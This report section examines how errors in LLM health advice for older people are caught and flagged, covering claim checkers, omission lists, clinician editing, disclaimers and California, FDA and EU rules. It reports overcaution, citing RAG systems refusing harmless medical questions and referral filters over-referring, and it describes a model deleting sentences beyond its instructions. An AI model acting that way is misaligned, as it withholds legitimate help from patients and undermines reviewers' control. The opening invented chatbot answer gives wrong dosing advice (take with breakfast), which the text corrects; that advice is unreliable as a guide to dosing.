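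The following text is invented. A 79-year-old woman has just received a prescription for weekly alendronic acid, a medicine for weak bones, and a chatbot writes:

> Alendronic acid lowers the risk of a hip fracture. Take one tablet on the same day each week. Take it with your breakfast so that it does not upset your stomach. Swallow it whole with a full glass of plain water.

| Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
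|---|---|---|
| It lowers the risk of a hip fracture | It reduces hip fractures in women with osteoporosis | Supported |
| The dose is one tablet on the same day each week | The same | Supported |
| People should take it with breakfast | Take it on an empty stomach, at least 30 minutes before food | Contradicted |
| People should swallow it whole with plain water | The same | Supported |

The check catches the breakfast claim, which matters because food prevents the body from absorbing the drug properly. After the system corrects that sentence, all four claims pass and the paragraph scores 100%.

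But the paragraph is still unsafe. It leaves out the advice to stay upright for at least 30 minutes after taking the tablet, which can damage the gullet if she lies down, and the warning that the medicine is unsuitable for people with severely reduced kidney function. The software only checks claims that appear in the text, so it cannot detect these omissions, just as it could not detect that metoprolol was missing from the earlier medicine list.

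Finding omissions requires a second check that starts from a list of statements the text must contain:

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{claims in the text}}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{required statements present}}{\text{required statements}}$$

If the list contains the four correct statements and the two missing warnings, the corrected paragraph scores 4/4 for support but only 4/6 for coverage. Kim and colleagues used lists like this to measure completeness and found that, without retrieval, GPT-4o's answers covered only about two-thirds of the required statements. However, somebody has to write a list for each subject and decide which warnings apply to which readers.

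Omissions were also more common than errors in a test of advice about older people's care. Pérez-Esteve, Guilabert and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Home Care*, asked three chatbots for instructions on ten tasks that relatives perform at home, such as injecting insulin, moving a patient and responding to choking. GPT-4o left out relevant details in six of the ten cases and gave incorrect information in one. The models date from 2024, and some omissions may have been minor because the researchers compared the instructions with detailed scripts by health professionals. Still, a claim checker would have missed most of the problems they found.

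### Checking against the reader's own record

The same method can catch mismatches if the software compares each claim with the person's health record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays. The system splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 facts from the record, and an LLM decides whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it. In one example, a summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The system flagged the statement because the notes gave a procedure as the reason.

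To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of sentences in LLM-written summaries. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of those sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but a consensus is easier to match than one other person's judgement.

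The high score is also a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches. In one summary printed in the paper, 27 of 30 statements were supported, so a checker that approved everything would score 90% without catching any errors. Clinicians also had trouble judging doubtful statements. When at least one of them marked a statement in an LLM-written summary as not supported, they agreed only about a third of the time.

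VeriFact does not check for omissions, and it treats the record as true. If an old note lists a medicine the patient stopped last year, a summary containing that medicine could pass. The record may also lack things the patient knows, such as tablets bought without a prescription, so a correct statement about them could fail. The tests used intensive care notes and summaries written for clinicians. A chatbot may have only a short profile to check against, and Chan and colleagues found structured profiles safer than narrative ones.

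### Asking for missing details

People often leave out details that would change the advice, and the obvious remedy is for the model to ask for them before answering. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one model scored 0.58 to 0.69 on medical questions when it had limited information about the patient, and 0.86 to 0.91 when it had full information.

A model that asks questions has to choose ones whose answers would change its advice. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which simply telling a model to ask questions made diagnoses less accurate. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists the possible diagnoses and then asks questions to distinguish between them. Its largest gain in diagnostic accuracy across several experiments was about 27 percentage points, so the usual gain was probably smaller.

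Patients also have to notice a chatbot's questions and answer them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* describes several rounds of testing with people who had real health concerns. In one round, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions, partly because long replies hid them. One person thought they were "rhetorical questions". The researchers then put the questions and the answer in separate columns, but a 75-year-old participant found a single column less confusing.

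In the final round, 130 people tried both this chatbot and an ordinary one, in random order. They rated the one that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the question-asking chatbot and 3.3 with the ordinary one. *Towards Better Health Conversations* measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether the extra questions made the advice more accurate.

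### Matching the wording to the evidence

Careful wording can also keep the text from presenting a possibility as a fact. For example, a hospital letter might mention "possible pneumonia", and a plain-language version might tell the patient "you have pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that LLMs systematically shift clinical text towards certainty when they rewrite it. Instructions to preserve the uncertainty did not fully prevent this. A check for supported facts could easily miss such a change, because the letter does mention pneumonia.

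Adding "please consult a doctor" to every answer does not solve the problem. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives this kind of generic hedge only 2 points on its five-point scale. To get the top score, an answer must separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, and suggest a sensible next step where relevant. For example, an answer about a new tremor might explain that an inhaler or an overactive thyroid could be the cause, and that a blood test can check the thyroid.

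Models do not communicate uncertainty reliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. This is a problem because a frightened patient may badly need to know that a complication is rare.

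Better wording would help only if readers respond to it. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, tentative phrasing made little difference to how confident a reply seemed. Saying exactly what is unknown might work better than a cautious tone, but Denecke and Gabarron did not test this.

### Refusing or referring

For some questions, the safest reply may be to send the person to a doctor or pharmacist. This could prevent serious harm from any kind of error, if the system recognises which questions are dangerous. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* treats this as a choice between answering, asking for more information and deferring. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces a set of high-risk medical questions for testing models. But such tests cannot show whether an older person would follow a referral or could get an appointment.

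Adding sources can also make a system less useful by leading the model to refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful material in retrieved passages could cause such refusals, with medicine among the subjects tested. Someone who asks for the safe daily limit of paracetamol might therefore get a refusal because the search also found a page about deliberate overdoses.

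Even a fairly accurate filter will refer many people unnecessarily if dangerous questions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people ask a question that needs a doctor, and the filter refers 90% of them and wrongly refers 10% of the others. It would refer 18 people correctly and 98 unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral is a small inconvenience for a person with a good pharmacist nearby, but someone with no affordable care might ignore it or ask a less cautious chatbot.

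### Doctors who edit the drafts

Clinicians can catch errors that software misses, including advice that is correct in general but wrong for a particular hospital. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine eye surgeons at two branches of an Indian hospital. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: typing an answer from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, or telling the model how to change its draft. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing how each was written.

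| | From scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Most drafts were accurate, but some contained important mistakes. One draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. That rule suits general anaesthesia, but surgeons usually remove cataracts under local anaesthesia. These patients needed to fast for only two hours and could have a light breakfast. The longer fast could be risky for an older person who takes insulin. The surgeons also changed the name of one type of operation to the type more common in India, and converted prices from dollars to rupees.

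Another draft wrongly assured patients that no needle goes into the eye. One surgeon corrected the statement and explained that some steps use needles. Another surgeon told the model to remove the sentence, which left the patient's question without a direct answer.

The surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine changes to wording or structure. They thought long answers would confuse patients, and they nearly always removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor". One surgeon complained that the AI was "overly cautious and ambivalent" when patients wanted a clear answer about swimming. A definite "no, not for the first month" is easier to follow than a list of conditions, and it is good advice when the evidence or the hospital's policy is clear.

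Giving instructions was often laborious. The 51 changed drafts took 134 instructions, and two drafts needed seven each. In five cases, the model failed to carry out an instruction as intended. In one, it removed the second sentence instead of the third. In another, it was told to remove the text "from eating onwards" and deleted two additional sentences. In a third, it was asked to remove the second and fourth sentences but removed only the second. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the surgeons notice these failures. Without the highlighting, a surgeon might have approved an answer from which the model had just deleted a warning.

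The surgeons, who were supposed to catch errors, also let some advice stand that they would not have given. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the bath. A surgeon who normally recommended two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

Answers based on GPT-4o's drafts were rated more accurate, complete and safe than those the surgeons typed themselves. Nobody rated the original drafts, so it is unclear whether the review made them safer. More than three-quarters of the answers in the editing condition were unchanged, so their ratings mostly reflect GPT-4o's writing. No patients took part, so the study can't show which answers they would have understood.

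### Time, length and the limits of review

At 28 seconds per answer, a doctor could review about 129 answers an hour. A service with 10,000 messages a day would need about 78 hours of doctors' time daily. Patients who wrote at night might have to wait until morning.

Checking text against a person's record takes much longer. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, each judged three times, or almost two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 statements. The surgeons in India could work faster because they were answering general questions and had no individual records to read.

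Software is cheaper but also adds delay, since a claim checker searches for evidence and calls a model for every claim. One psychologist who tried GLOSS estimated that an answer took about a minute. That wait might matter to someone asking about chest pain, though it would hardly matter for a summary that arrives each morning.

Longer answers are also harder to check. The answers in Kim and colleagues' study averaged about 20 statements. If each statement had a 98% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, about 67% of such answers (0.98²⁰) would contain no errors. With 30 statements, the figure would fall to 55%. Extra caveats and background therefore make an answer more likely to contain an error, even when each addition is probably true.

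Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or trained counsellors could review most answers and pass only risky or unclear ones to doctors. Doctors could then spend more time on questions about medicines and less on routine ones, such as when to wash one's hair. But the first reviewer has to recognise the risky answers, and an answer with a missing warning can look ordinary. A short list of required warnings for each high-risk medicine would help reviewers spot such omissions, though someone would have to keep the lists up to date.

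## Warnings, help for readers, and legal duties

Some errors will get past every check, and most answers from consumer chatbots reach people without a clinician reading them first. A warning may lead the reader to notice an error, or to ask somebody before acting on the answer.

### How often chatbots add warnings

Older chatbots' answers to medical questions included disclaimers more often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements of the model's limits as disclaimers, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave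 no disclaimers.

The speed of the decline is uncertain because the starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. But disclaimers were clearly rare in the 2025 models. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, which matter most to people who take many medicines.

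The same researchers report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell to 1.05% in 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Including Gemini would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

By 2025, chatbots had mostly stopped mentioning their limits but still advised people to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put 227 real patient questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025, a few months after Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou's study. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, who found the decline in disclaimers, had deliberately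 left out phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician", because these don't mention the model's own limits. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second plainly told the person to see a professional.

Readers learn little from a referral that comes with nearly every answer. Reis and colleagues rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, yet most of GPT-4o's answers to these still advised seeing a professional. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got weaker advice. Some of the people in those 40 cases may have needed only a prompt appointment. The grading was also imperfect, because GPT-4o did it and agreed only moderately with two doctors. All four models gave stronger referrals to more urgent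 questions.

The instructions a model receives also affect how often it includes a warning. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, the share of answers with a cautionary statement ranged from 1.3% to 77.3% depending on the model and the prompt. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, and Claude added one to 60.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so current rates could be quite different.

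Warnings that do appear may be easy to miss. Gregory reports in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down its warnings that AI-written medical advice may be wrong. Google responds that it tells people in the summaries when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information.

A disclaimer is also a poor sign that an answer is dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers to a case that carried a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that were potentially harmful.

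### General warnings and lower trust

Chatbots usually warn users with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the standard line. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it. The cards covered either LLM risks in general or health risks in particular, and some sets also explained how LLMs work. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations and rated their trust in AI for health information.

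Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 after the cards. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones, and explaining how LLMs work made no clear difference. But people who had read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on an LLM (3.85 out of 5, against 3.97 with the standard line).

Trust fell more among people who knew less about AI, which is encouraging because they had initially trusted it more. The cards were associated with greater confidence among people who knew more about AI and less confidence among those who do not enjoy analytical thinking. The cards shifted people's preference towards ordinary web search for medical questions and help with an impairment, but people still preferred the LLM for emotional companionship.

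Only 24 participants were 65 or older. Participants rated their trust soon after spending several minutes reading about AI's faults, so the effect might fade within days. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, and lower trust can make people reject both.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Without a warning, readers accept 60% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. A general warning cuts these rates by a third, to 40% and 60%. A warning placed at the doubtful claims instead cuts them to 30% for wrong answers and 85% for right ones.

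| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| General warning | 40 | 540 | 6.9% |
| Warning at doubtful claims | 30 | 765 | 3.8% |

With the general warning, readers avoid 20 wrong answers but also miss 270 right ones. That could be worthwhile if the wrong answers concern blood thinners and the reader can easily call a pharmacist, but it would be bad for someone who then goes without advice about a real emergency.

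### Marking the doubtful words

The targeted warning in the example works well only because the system can identify which claims are doubtful, which is difficult in practice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one method with 400 US adults. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw a fixed disclaimer, while others saw the model's low-probability words highlighted.

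These are the results for the logic questions when a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| | Kept own answer when the advice was bad | Took the advice when it was good |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 44% | 66% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 56% | 71% |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 52% |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice. It may also have put them off good advice, although that difference could be due to chance. The plain disclaimer did best overall on these questions. On the jars, neither method clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

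The result may have been disappointing partly because a word can have a low probability even when the fact it expresses is not in doubt. A model might split its probability between "tablet" and "pill" while giving a wrong dose a high probability. A claim checker that compares the text with a medicines list would be a better basis for highlighting, but Bo and colleagues did not test one. Their tasks were also unrelated to health, and the participants' average age was 43.5.

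### Source links

Links let readers check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented LLM. Without an explanation or links, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers. Adding links reduced this to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. A good warning should do both, though the improvement here was modest.

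Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time even if they had clicked, and 24.2% if they had not. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference can't all be attributed to the links. Some participants seem to have benefited without clicking, because they were suspicious of answers that had no links.

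Links helped participants less when Theta also explained its reasoning. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants were correct 31.8% of the time with links alone and 23.1% of the time with both links and an explanation. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the smaller benefit is probably more realistic.

The questions were not about health, and the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Health links can be much worse, as in the stem cell audit, and a link to a clinic could make a wrong answer more convincing. An older person with poor eyesight may also find a quotation of the relevant sentence more useful than a link to a long leaflet.

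### Prompts to ask a professional

A prompt to ask a pharmacist gives the reader something to do. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* recommends persistent disclaimers, links to reputable health agencies and prompts such as "Consult your doctor about this information", but does not measure their effects.

Experiments on disclaimers have had conflicting results. Reis and colleagues cite one in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. They also cite *Always Check Important Information!*, which describes three experiments on AI-written science text, as evidence that disclaimers alone may have little effect. Denecke and Gabarron's results were mixed too. None of this research seems to have compared a vague referral with a specific one, such as "Before you take ibuprofen, ask your pharmacist whether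 it is safe with apixaban." Because the specific referral identifies the danger, it might help even a reader who never asks a pharmacist.

### Help designed with older people

In *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults*, Peng, Lee and Lim (2024) invited 17 older adults to five workshops of up to two hours. Participants described times they had encountered misinformation, looked at existing chatbots and then imagined how a chatbot might have helped.

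Their main difficulty was dealing with people who believed a false claim, rather than spotting the claim themselves. They wanted a chatbot to help them discuss a claim with a friend or relative without quarrelling. They also wanted to learn how to reach their own conclusions rather than rely on a machine's verdict. Some were wary of chatbots in general because they distrusted technology companies and governments' ability to regulate them, so Peng and colleagues recommend drawing on sources that older people already trust.

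These wishes are good reasons to build something more than a fact-checker, but nobody measured whether such a chatbot would help people catch errors. The workshops also covered misinformation from any source, and a chatbot that helps people with a neighbour's false claim can still produce false information itself.

### Reading AI answers together

Some patients already ask other people for help with AI answers. In *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), Feng He studied 337 discussions of AI on a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma (a blood cancer) and their caregivers. In about one discussion in six, the person who brought up AI felt overwhelmed by what it had written. One young caregiver had asked an AI tool about a parent's scan before doctors had confirmed a diagnosis, and read that survival was unlikely. Forum members shared their own experiences and persuaded the caregiver to wait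 for the laboratory results and a specialist.

In 81.6% of the discussions, members at least partly met the person's request. In 73.3%, they did not comment on the AI. Even when someone asked the forum to weigh an AI answer against other advice, members usually discussed the illness and ignored the AI.

The forum did correct some errors. A caregiver repeated a chatbot's claim that national insurance now covered an expensive drug. The claim was easy to check, and members quickly established that patients still had to pay for it. In another discussion, an AI reading of a very low blood result frightened someone. A member suggested that the AI had misread the report, but the uploaded report showed that the result was abnormal. Anyone who relied on the member's reassurance might have delayed getting help.

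The forum also attracted advertising. One account repeatedly recommended two AI tools in near-identical posts, and Feng He excluded 45 of its discussions from the main analysis.

The study measured whether people got a response, not whether they ended up with correct information or made better decisions. An LLM did the first round of coding, and only Feng He checked it. The participants' ages are unknown. An older person without a forum might get similar help from a daughter or a patient group, but a group can only correct an error if someone in it knows it is wrong.

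### Training that nobody has tested

Training for older people or their caregivers is the most obvious gap. *Harm Reduction Strategies* suggests teaching patients to ask for information ("Explain X") instead of decisions ("Should I take medication A?"), perhaps with a health worker's help. This might make people less likely to change a dose on a chatbot's advice. But explanations could still be wrong, and a person frightened by a new symptom may well want a decision.

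No published trial appears to have measured how many errors older people or caregivers catch after being taught to check LLM health answers. Zhou and colleagues' experiment used cards as a kind of brief training but measured only attitudes. A useful trial would show participants right and wrong answers about the kinds of medicines they take, and test them again some months later. For people with dementia, training the relative who manages the tablets would make more sense.

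### California's rules

The legal rules for AI-written health advice can depend on who sends it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and to explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the label must stay visible throughout. The law applies if an older woman in California asks her clinic's messaging service whether she can take ibuprofen with apixaban and an LLM writes the reply, but not if she asks ChatGPT herself, because no healthcare provider is sending her the answer.

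The clinic does not need the label if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is sensible when the review is careful, but the eye surgeons who edited GPT-4o's drafts sometimes approved advice they would not have given themselves. Under the exemption, the patient would have had no sign that an AI wrote that advice.

Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, covers consumer chatbots. It prohibits developers and companies that deploy AI from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. A chatbot that introduced itself as "Dr Lee, your cardiologist" would clearly violate the law, but one that confidently gave the wrong dose without implying that it was a licensed human would not.

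### Wellness product or medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as with an app sold to adjust a patient's insulin. These rules do not cover low-risk wellness software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, such as an app that suggests a daily walk. A separate exemption covers software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals rather than patients.

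A general chatbot usually falls outside device regulation because its maker offers it for information. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with a statement that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps the company's legal position whether or not it changes what readers do, but it isn't conclusive, because regulators can also consider how a company promotes its product. In their review, Anil and colleagues similarly say that an LLM intended to inform treatment decisions probably counts as a medical device, while one intended for general health information may not, though data-protection and consumer law still apply.

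People use chatbots for more than their intended purpose. If an older man asks a general chatbot whether to double his dose of water tablets and the answer is yes, he has received treatment advice from a product that no regulator has reviewed for that use.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers consumer chatbots that answer older people's questions. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-written text in a form that software can detect, though readers would not normally see the mark. These duties began to apply in August 2026.

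The Act also requires a visible label on some AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty falls on whoever uses the AI to produce the text, although DeVerna and colleagues describe it as a duty on platforms. Text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for is exempt. The duty would not apply to a private answer about someone's tablets, because that answer is not published.

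None of these transparency duties requires a chatbot to warn that an answer may be wrong. Labeling text as AI-generated may also do little to protect the reader. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A label is still useful to a patient's daughter who wants to know whether a page of instructions came from the hospital.

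### Access to conversations, and reports of harm

DeVerna and colleagues argue that harms from AI health text go unrecorded, and they want lawmakers in the US and elsewhere to go further. They first propose giving users a right to retrieve their own health conversations, much as patients can obtain their medical records. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning might then have been able to read what ChatGPT wrote. Many chatbots already save past conversations, so the right would matter most when someone has deleted one or when the answer came from a search summary that left no copy.

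Someone else would have to make the request for a person with dementia. A relative with legal authority might need to read the conversation to explain a sudden illness, but might also find questions about depression or incontinence that the person meant to keep private. If relatives had full access, the person would lose the kind of control that the mother in the home study had over what her son read.

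The second proposal is a reporting system like the one for harmful drugs. Users would report harmful exchanges, companies would disclose the ones they had flagged internally, and investigators would look for patterns that no single doctor could see. If 40 reports revealed the same wrong advice about apixaban, the company could correct it for every user, which could prevent many injuries.

But people have to review the reports. Suppose a service handles a million health conversations a day and one in a thousand leads to a report. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 reports would take about 167 hours a day, or the work of 21 full-time staff. DeVerna and colleagues state that every major AI company already has the technical means to build these systems, but they do not estimate the cost. A small developer might struggle to afford it.

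Like published cases, reports could not show the rate of injury. A reporting system would therefore be better for finding repeated errors than for showing whether chatbots are safe for frail people.

The third proposal is to give independent researchers direct, continuing access to the systems people actually use, in every language those systems support. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and benchmarks reveal little about how people use the answers. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers some access, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short of what the law requires.

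Privacy is the main objection to both reporting and research access. Health conversations can contain diagnoses, medicines and family details, and mainstream chatbots fall outside the privacy rules that protect medical records. Removing names may not be enough, since an 88-year-old with a rare disease in a small town could still be identified. DeVerna and colleagues accept that any scheme must specify who may see the data, which parts they may see and how the data will be protected. Researchers could analyse conversations on a secure system without taking copies away, although this adds to the cost.

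### Who answers for a wrong answer

DeVerna and colleagues also propose that companies treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and draw answers only from sources vetted by professional medical societies. Their complaint that chatbots handle a question about chest pain like one about restaurant hours is exaggerated, since all four models in Reis and colleagues' study gave stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms. Vetted sources could reduce errors, but they may not cover a reader's combination of illnesses.

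For injuries that still occur, DeVerna and colleagues want to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. They also want the US Congress to remove any protection for harmful AI health content under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Whether Section 230 covers chatbot answers is unsettled. The court in the Munich case about Google's AI Overviews treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that telling users to check the results removes the company's responsibility. If other courts apply that reasoning to medical harm, a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" would give companies much less protection.

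Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent dangerous errors, but it could also lead them to refuse more questions. Those refusals would most harm people who cannot afford a doctor.
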